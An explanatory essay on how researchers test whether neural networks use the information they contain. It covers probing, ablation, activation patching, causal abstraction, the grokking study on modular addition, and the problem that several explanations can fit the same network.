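BERT appears to use information about parts of speech to predict words. Deleting the coarse part-of-speech categories lowered its accuracy on hidden conjunctions by 74 points, but on hidden nouns by only 9. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", which are mistakes one would expect if it lacked information about what kind of word belonged there. But the method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property that seems unused may still be present in another form.

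These networks are all small and old by current standards, but their main lesson still holds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) treats it as established that a model need not use the information a probe can decode from it, and describes a wider move towards experiments that alter activations.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar gap in very small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's attention mechanism lets each position draw information from earlier ones. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly recover how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting this information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner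 reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection reduced it by about 1 point. However, further interventions indicated that the deleted information helps determine where attention goes. A deletion that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore show only that the network does not use the information at the place where it was deleted.

Language models can also give a wrong answer while their activations contain the right one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer on 74 per cent of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2 per cent expected from guessing. The paper takes this as support for the view that the information was present but not used. However, a probe trained on the correct answers may complete a calculation that the model left unfinished.

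### Criteria for representation

Philosophers had been working on the difference between carrying information and representing something long before anyone probed a language model. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their ideas into three criteria that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all three:

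- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong, as when it indicates a plural although the noun is singular.

Millière and Buckner point out that ordinary probing is evidence only that a network contains information. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the pattern that carries it and check that the behaviour changes in the way the hypothesis predicts, rather than just getting worse. BERT's substitution of "rotate" for "and" is closer to such a change than its fall in accuracy is.

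*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason for requiring misrepresentation with the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responded in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. We could say that it misrepresents the outlets as faces, or equally that it represents "face or face-like outlet", in which case it is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. One answer, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents whatever evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the function depends on the later parts of the system that use the state.

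*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also favors a general account of representation over Harding's, which is tied to a particular task. Misrepresentation is still useful as evidence. If a pattern for "plural" appears by mistake after a singular noun and the network then chooses a plural verb, the mistake helps show what the pattern represents in the network.

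Baker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information instead of trying to settle on one definition: information that is useful for a goal, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful, but the brain must process them extensively before that information is in a usable format. Researchers commonly treat information as usable if a linear probe can find it, because a network's next layer, like the probe, begins by taking weighted sums.

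According to Baker and colleagues, some research requires a representation only to carry information, some requires it to be useful or usable, and some requires evidence that it is actually used. They don't rank these notions. They argue that research on usable information can give a how-possibly explanation, but that a how-actually explanation needs evidence of actual use. A claim to have found the mechanism inside a particular trained network therefore needs evidence that the network uses the information.

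### Elman's clusters

Elman's word clusters easily meet the information criterion. He found them without using labels, so there was no probe that could have memorised which words were nouns.

The clusters of hidden patterns meet the use criterion only in part. The output units receive everything through the hidden units, and the words likely to follow a noun differ from those likely to follow a verb. A network that predicts both correctly must therefore use some difference between its noun patterns and its verb patterns. This argument does not extend to every branch of the tree. When "bread" or "plate" was the third word of a sentence, it ended the sentence, and the program generated the next one independently, so knowing whether the noun was a food or a breakable thing did not help predict the next word. The hidden patterns for nouns in that position may have differed simply because the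 context units still held a trace of "eat" or "smash", though the difference could matter when such a noun came first in a sentence. Clustering cannot show which distinctions the network uses. Testing that would require deleting a distinction, such as food against breakable, and seeing whether the predictions changed.

Suppose we put "bread" where only a human noun can occur, and its hidden pattern moves towards those of the human nouns. If the pattern's function is to indicate the category of the current word, the network has misrepresented bread as a person. But if its function is to indicate what is likely to come next, the pattern may be right for the context. Chater and Conkey's result lends some support to this second reading, since their hidden patterns fell into much cleaner categories when they grouped them by the word to be predicted. Elman's result with "zog" doesn't show which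 reading is right, because he put the word only where "man" could occur, so it never conflicted with its context.

### Why unused information can still matter

Information that a network does not use can still matter to cognitive scientists. Many of their questions are about learning, and information in the hidden units can show what a learner could pick up from a given input. Even if the difference between foods and breakable things played no part in the predictions of Elman's network, its presence shows that word order carries information about the difference, and that a network trained only to predict words ends up with it in an accessible form.

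Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound. They cannot use it yet, but it becomes useful as they learn the language. A definition that counts only what affects behaviour now would exclude the phrase. Ravichander and colleagues also accept that a probe can show what information is available to a later system that builds on the same activations.

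This kind of argument works only if the information came from the input in question. Most of the information about tense in Ravichander's networks came from word vectors trained elsewhere, so it is little evidence of what a network can learn from judging pairs of sentences. The method of finding the information also matters, because a probe learns from thousands of correct labels, whereas nobody tells a young child which words are nouns. Elman's clustering used no labels, so it is better evidence of what a child could find in speech than an accurate probe is.

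## Explaining a trained network by intervening on it

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see how its output changes. Deleting the difference between foods and breakable things from Elman's hidden units would be one example. The simplest interventions show only that some part of the network affects the output, while more careful ones test a specific claim about what that part does.

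### The causal standard

Millière and Buckner argue that writing down every weight in a trained network and every sum it performs doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does in a particular case. We can already write all of this down, and in one sense that explains the network, but the result is one enormous mathematical function. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that one can settle how a language model works by pointing out that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next word.

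Millière and Buckner ask instead for a mechanistic explanation, which identifies a system's parts, what the parts do to one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Claims about what the parts do are causal, and they take their test for causation from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain. Similarly, changing information that a network contains but doesn't use won't change the network's behaviour.

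In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex trained networks much as biologists study organisms, because training creates working parts that nobody designed. They describe three activities familiar from biology. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into smaller functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned.

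Their example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A group of units in its first five layers, with about 50,000 weights and other adjustable numbers, detects curves. The researchers traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors and found that units responding to edges feed units responding to lines and slight curves, which feed the detectors. Tests with artificial images ruled out the possibility that the detectors respond only to certain curved objects, since they responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images very much as the original did. The handmade network shows only that the plan can detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 follows the plan is that the researchers found the plan in InceptionV1's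 own weights.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what goes wrong. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to 0, and mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Early connectionists often disabled units at random to show that performance declined gradually, as it does in a damaged brain. Later researchers removed particular units, or particular directions in the BERT experiments, to find out what those did.

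An ablation usually removes several things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting some of them to zero could spoil the answer by destroying any of these. Activation patching lets the researcher choose which one to change:

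1. Pick two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the model.

If patching changes the output, the patched activations carry information about the landmark, and the model uses it. Because both prompts are English statements about a location, patching will not find the parts that deal with language or with locations in general. The result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

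The result also depends on which prompt supplies the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit combines the two words and produces "Prize". If we run the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwrite either component with its activations on random words, the answer disappears, so both are necessary. If we run the model on random words and give one component at a time its activations from "Nobel Peace", only the later unit produces "Prize". The copying component fails because "Peace" is still missing.

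Now suppose a model has two components and either is enough by itself. Overwriting one doesn't change the answer, because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss components in one of these arrangements. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure of success or the way of corrupting the prompt could also lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

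### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching shows where a network uses the difference between two inputs. To test an account of how the network uses it, we need an algorithm that predicts the result of each patch. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

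Suppose a certain group of hidden units holds S. We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. We also run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the group's activations, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. Then we run the base input again, replacing the group's activations with the saved ones. The network should add 9 to the base input's z and output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, with an algorithm used to predict the output.

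An output of 12 is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the hypothesis. To see why, we can work out what the swap would give if the units held something else. The last column uses (4, 7, 9) as the source.

| What the units hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
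| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

The swap with the first source doesn't reveal which two numbers the network added first, because each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number it replaces. The swap with the second source distinguishes all the possibilities. Because some pairs of inputs leave the order ambiguous, the method needs many pairs. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 inputs, and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source.

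The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every swap has the predicted result, both for S and for the units that hold z. In general, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as making the corresponding change to that part has on the network's. The algorithm can leave out most of the network's connections and still qualify.

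Real networks seldom meet it perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps tested

If 900,000 of the million swaps came out as predicted, the accuracy would be 90 per cent. Geiger and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences contained many words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT was right 88 per cent of the time on new pairs, and swaps showed that it partly followed the logical steps used to generate the answers. A recurrent network that was right only 46 per cent of the time showed no sign of following these steps.

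### Learning which direction to swap

The three-number example assumes that S has a group of units to itself, but training gives a network no reason to keep its variables in separate units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how the assumption can mislead, using a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

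h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this, at 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network correctly computes whether both inputs are 1. To test the obvious hypothesis, that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. If h₁ held the first input, the network would now have two 1s and output "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is "false". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the accuracy on swaps is 93.75 per cent, although the network classifies every ordinary input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes another network that is correct on all four inputs but reaches only 81.25 per cent on swaps.

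The network does hold the first input, but across both units. Apart from rounding, the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁. We can think of this combination as a direction, r = (0.94, 0.34), in the plane of possible activations. To swap the first input, we change the base activations along r and leave them alone in every other direction:

new h = h(base) + [r · h(source) − r · h(base)] r

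Here r · h multiplies each activation by the matching number in r and adds the results. For our pair, r · h is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the new activations are (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", which is correct.

In a large network nobody knows the direction beforehand, and a variable may need several. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns them. It uses a rotation R, which re-describes the activations in new coordinates:

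new h = R⁻¹ [P₀ R h(base) + P₁ R h(source)]

P₁ keeps the coordinates that should hold the variable, P₀ keeps all the others, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. The search runs many swaps, compares the network's output with the output the algorithm predicts, and adjusts R in small steps to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay frozen.

Geiger and colleagues tested this method on a task from psychology research on relational reasoning. The network receives four objects and has to decide whether the first pair and the last pair are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. When the researchers made swaps along the learned directions in the first hidden layer, the network's output matched this algorithm's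 predictions up to 100 per cent of the time. Searching through groups of whole units gave 60 per cent at best. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does the rest in the final step, also solves the task, but swaps based on it did no better than chance.

These accuracies come from the swaps that the search used to fit the rotation, and they are the best of three runs, so they are probably a little flattering. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses the stricter practice of testing the learned rotation on swaps it was not fitted to. (A search with enough freedom can also succeed where it shouldn't, a problem for the next section.)

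### A network that adds around a clock

The most complete account of how a trained network performs its task is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112. Like Elman's words, each number had its own arbitrary code, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network scored each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

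The algorithm they found treats numbers as rotations. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Full turns don't change the final position, so there is no need to subtract 12.

The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles. For two numbers a and b, it goes through four steps:

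1. It converts a and b into the cosine and sine of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns made in going once through all 113 numbers.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c), by a third identity of the same sort. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less if it isn't.
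4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for c.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is 8 too large scores 1.4.

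Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent where the network first encodes the numbers, and later parts made significant use of five. This suggests that the network uses waves in its computation, but it doesn't show what the network does with them.

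The intermediate results are better evidence. The algorithm needs the cosine and sine of the total angle at each of the five frequencies, ten quantities in all. Ten directions in the hidden layer determined the output almost completely. For each direction, the formula for the corresponding quantity accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the activations. Most individual hidden units were also consistent with the algorithm. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the unit's variation.

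They then intervened on the network and measured the effects by the loss, a penalty that rises as the network assigns less probability to the right answer.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent.
- Replacing the activations of the 433 units with values calculated from the formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.
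- Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73).

The loss was already only 0.00000024, so a fall of 70 per cent makes no practical difference to the answers, but it does show that the discarded activity was not helping to produce them. Replacing the 433 units with formulas is a more demanding test than an ordinary ablation, because a wrong formula would have produced wrong answers. The formulas are still approximations, and some of what individual units do remains unexplained.

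### Why the network suddenly generalised

The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed, sudden improvement grokking. The network's behaviour alone suggests that it memorised the answers and learned the general rule much later.

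Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. These measurements divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to 1,400 passes.** The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
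- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400 passes.** The network relied more and more on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. Its performance on new pairs hardly changed.
- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes.** The memorised answers faded away, and performance on new pairs improved suddenly.

The cause seems to be weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once both can fit the training pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay by comparing the memorised solution to noise that hides the general solution until the noise has shrunk enough. In line with this, the networks did not show grokking without weight decay or something similar, and there was no delay with enough training data.

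The network's behaviour alone could not have revealed this, because its accuracy on both the training pairs and the new ones stayed flat for 8,000 passes while the mechanism was changing. But Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network before they could construct their measurements, which depend on its five frequencies. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the sudden improvement would come.

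### How far such explanations reach

The study dates from 2023, and its network was tiny even then. Researchers have since extended the analysis to related tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometric steps in a network that does modular addition with images of numbers. Other training settings can produce different algorithms, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), so the study's explanation may not apply to every network that learns the task.

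No explanation of a large language model is nearly as complete as this one. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude in their review, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most research addresses only parts of the problem, such as finding where a model represents some feature or which components contribute to one behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by making the search also learn how many dimensions a variable needs. But this kind of search tests an algorithm the researcher has already thought of, for one task at a time.

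Kästner and Crook are more optimistic. They argue that a model with 175 billion parameters is not too complex to explain, because the same patterns recur within a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. This seems right for explaining how a model performs one task. Whether it holds for a model's behaviour as a whole is still an open question. The curve detectors don't settle it, because they are a small part of one image classifier.

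### Relevance, role and organisation

With partial explanations it is especially important to know how much an intervention has established. The five principles of Hu and colleagues are, in outline:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single units, directions or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
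4. Distinguish the roles of the components from their organisation.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and across networks, and then reconsider the first choice.

They add that every result depends on how the researchers made their measurements, as Zhang and Nanda found with patching.

Modular multiplication shows why the first principle matters. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks learn to multiply by adding exponents, and that earlier researchers missed this because they put the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with 7 positions, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³), we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. If we arrange the numbers by exponent, the network's activations contain waves of only a few frequencies. The earlier researchers saw waves of every frequency and concluded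 that the algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret.

A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it contributes to the behaviour. Ablation is good for establishing relevance, but it can mislead us about how much a component matters, because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled a layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the paper found that this compensation made up about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3, and we could easily mistake 3 for the head's normal contribution.

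Hu and colleagues base their example on *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which disabled single heads in the model Pythia-1B across a million words and word pieces. Other components partly restored the effects of many heads in later layers, by an amount that varied with the text. Brains pose a similar problem. Temporarily silencing a certain region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet a bird with permanent damage there soon recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to disturbance of other circuits that receive signals from the region. In both cases, the result of the intervention depends on the rest of the system as well as the part disabled.

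To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what it does and deriving predictions that would fail if it did something else. Interchange interventions are designed for this, but even a perfect score can leave the role unclear. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied a version of BERT that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions that seemed to represent whether the first word implied the second, and swapping these always produced the predicted output. But the researchers could split the directions into one set that identified the first word and another that identified the second, and swapping only the first word's set still produced the predicted output up to 98 per cent of the time. The network was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the task with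 four objects, the directions did not split in this way, so the network trained on that task does represent whether a pair matches.

Even when we know each component's role, we may not know how the components are organised. Suppose component A affects the output and component B receives signals from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B adjusts the strength of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets a change in A reach only one chosen component. The modular addition study goes further than most in establishing relevance, role and organisation. Removing the five frequencies showed that they were relevant, the ten quantities identified the directions' role, and the trigonometric identities connected each step to the next.

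### What modular addition tells us about human arithmetic

Nanda and colleagues collected no data from people and made no claims about them. Their network had never counted anything, and nothing required it to treat 36 and 37 as neighbours. At frequency 42, adding 1 turns the angle by about 134 degrees, so 36 and 37 are more than a third of a circle apart. To work out what time it will be five hours after nine, someone might count on from nine, add the numbers and subtract 12, or picture a clock face. Picturing a clock face is a little like the network's method, but this is not evidence that people use five frequencies, or cosines.

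We could test whether people use the network's method by timing them as they add. Someone who counts up from the first number should take longer over 9 + 5 than over 9 + 2, whereas the network goes through the same steps for every pair. If people were slower with larger numbers, that would be evidence that they don't use the network's method. The test would work just as well if a mathematician had invented the method and no network had learned it.

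The same gap exists in the example with three numbers. Geiger and colleagues (2021) suggest that a person "might follow" the procedure of adding the first two numbers and then the third. If the result of every swap in a network matched that procedure, we would know how the network adds, but we would still be guessing that people add this way. A person adding 7, 8 and 2 may well start with 8 + 2 to make ten.

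The explanation of grokking is a more useful source of hypotheses. A child's sudden improvement may likewise follow a long period in which a new method develops without affecting the child's answers. But in the network this process depended on weight decay, so a psychologist applying the explanation to children would have to identify what plays that role in a child and find signs of the new method before the answers improve.

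The network that compared pairs of objects bears more directly on a dispute in cognitive science. Some psychologists and philosophers have doubted that a network could follow an algorithm with distinct variables unless its designer had built them in. This network had only ordinary layers and learned from examples, yet the swaps indicate that it computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Its success on the task could not have shown this, because the rival algorithm also succeeds. Geiger and colleagues (2023) say that cognitive scientists widely assume the same algorithm for this task. The network shows that learning can produce such an algorithm, but it adds no evidence that people use it.

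## When several explanations fit the same network

The swaps in the four-object network ruled out one rival algorithm, the one that stores the identity of the first object, but a third algorithm that nobody thought to try might also have passed the test. A perfect score on interchange interventions is good evidence for an algorithm only if most other algorithms would have scored worse. In some small networks, many other algorithms also get perfect scores.

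### Forty-five thousand readings of XOR

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one value for each of its unknown quantities. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for explaining a network also single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It is small enough for a computer to check a very large share of the possible explanations, and they searched in two ways.

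In one search, Méloux and colleagues started by locating circuits that could compute XOR. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that leads from input to output. They ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of these as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

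So many readings are possible because we choose which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. Nothing in the unit itself favours either threshold, and both readings remain possible if the later units can be read in ways that fit them.

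The other search began with an algorithm. We can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", as "A without B, or B without A", or with dozens of other formulas. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect scores on interchange interventions, including some for each formula.

These totals exaggerate the variety. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, and they count a circuit with one extra connection as a new circuit. XOR is also a weak test because, apart from random noise, it has only four inputs. That gives 16 pairs of base and source, compared with a million for sums of three digits. But we wanted to know how this network computes XOR, and perfect scores can't tell us that if even two different formulas get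 them.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate.

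Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so we can learn little from these counts about how many explanations such a model would allow. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

### Maps that do the computing

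Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables by rotating a network's activations into new coordinates. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible translation between activations and the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow every reversible map, under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

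The network that adds three digits illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose it computes x + y first, but we wrongly hypothesize that it computes x + z first.

1. Each input produces its own activation vector, so the vector works like a serial number. An unrestricted map can look up the number for the base input (1, 2, 3), write x + z = 4 in one coordinate and keep the serial number in the others.
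2. For the source input (4, 7, 9), the map writes 13 in that coordinate. We copy the 13 into the base run.
3. Now the map has to turn the result back into activations. No ordinary input combines 13 with the serial number of (1, 2, 3), so we may design the map to send this combination wherever we like. We choose activations that make the later layers output 13 + 2 = 15.

The false hypothesis predicts 15, so the swap succeeds, but it does so because of the map, since the network never adds x to z. The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has activations that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that the network has enough units to hold the variables in the right order with some to spare, and that it solves the task.

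A map that exists on paper might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. For a realistic task, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. Only the two larger models had learned the task. But with a powerful non-linear map, swaps gave the predicted output every time, even in models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

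Sutter and colleagues also repeated the four-object experiment. Non-linear maps scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks and nearly 100 per cent at every layer of trained ones, whereas linear maps did much worse at the third layer. But in practice even a flexible map did not match every algorithm. The rival algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they think is because their non-linear map was too small to make it fit.

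The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own success at the task, as they should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. There is also evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. A restricted map may therefore miss what the network does, but an unrestricted one will find almost anything, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

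Restricting the maps doesn't solve the XOR problem either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole units, without rotation, and still found several perfect explanations.

Testing on new inputs is a more general remedy. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names that were not in its own training data, its accuracy was low. This would be expected if the map had memorised what to do with particular sentences, since a map that captured how the model represents the order of the names should work for any names.

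### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. The researchers wanted to show that if we test thousands of places and accept any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty, we'll find hundreds of false positives.

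*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise, with a randomly weighted copy of BERT in place of the salmon. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer were correlated with whether the review was favourable, and several correlations passed the usual significance threshold. A probe also predicted whether the review was favourable better than chance.

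The two findings have different causes. The experimenters deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect that the correlations would disappear if it were applied. The probe's success need not be an accident. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vectors for "awful" and "boring" go with bad reviews. The vectors do contain the information the probe uses, but this doesn't show that BERT had learned to judge films.

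Other methods share this weakness with probes. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active components, have found components that look meaningful in untrained language models. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on randomly initialized Pythia models are another example.

The paper's proposed test is to run the whole analysis again on randomised versions of the network and see whether the trained one stands out. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test needn't be expensive. For probing, it removed some false discoveries and made the apparent effects considerably smaller. Other comparisons answer narrower questions:

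- Resetting one block of layers can show whether training in that block matters.
- Shuffling the labels can show how much the probe achieves by memorising.
- A partly trained version can show whether the structure appears before the ability does.

The paper calls it a low bar for an explanation to fit the trained network better than a randomised one. Two incompatible algorithms can both fit the trained network far better than random ones. When this happens, the paper recommends testing more varied interventions, aimed at points where the algorithms disagree, and reporting every explanation that remains instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Leaving out difficult tests can't narrow the candidates, because an explanation that passes every test also passes any subset of them.

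### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, now called the clock algorithm. Others, equally accurate, used one that nobody had described, the pizza algorithm.

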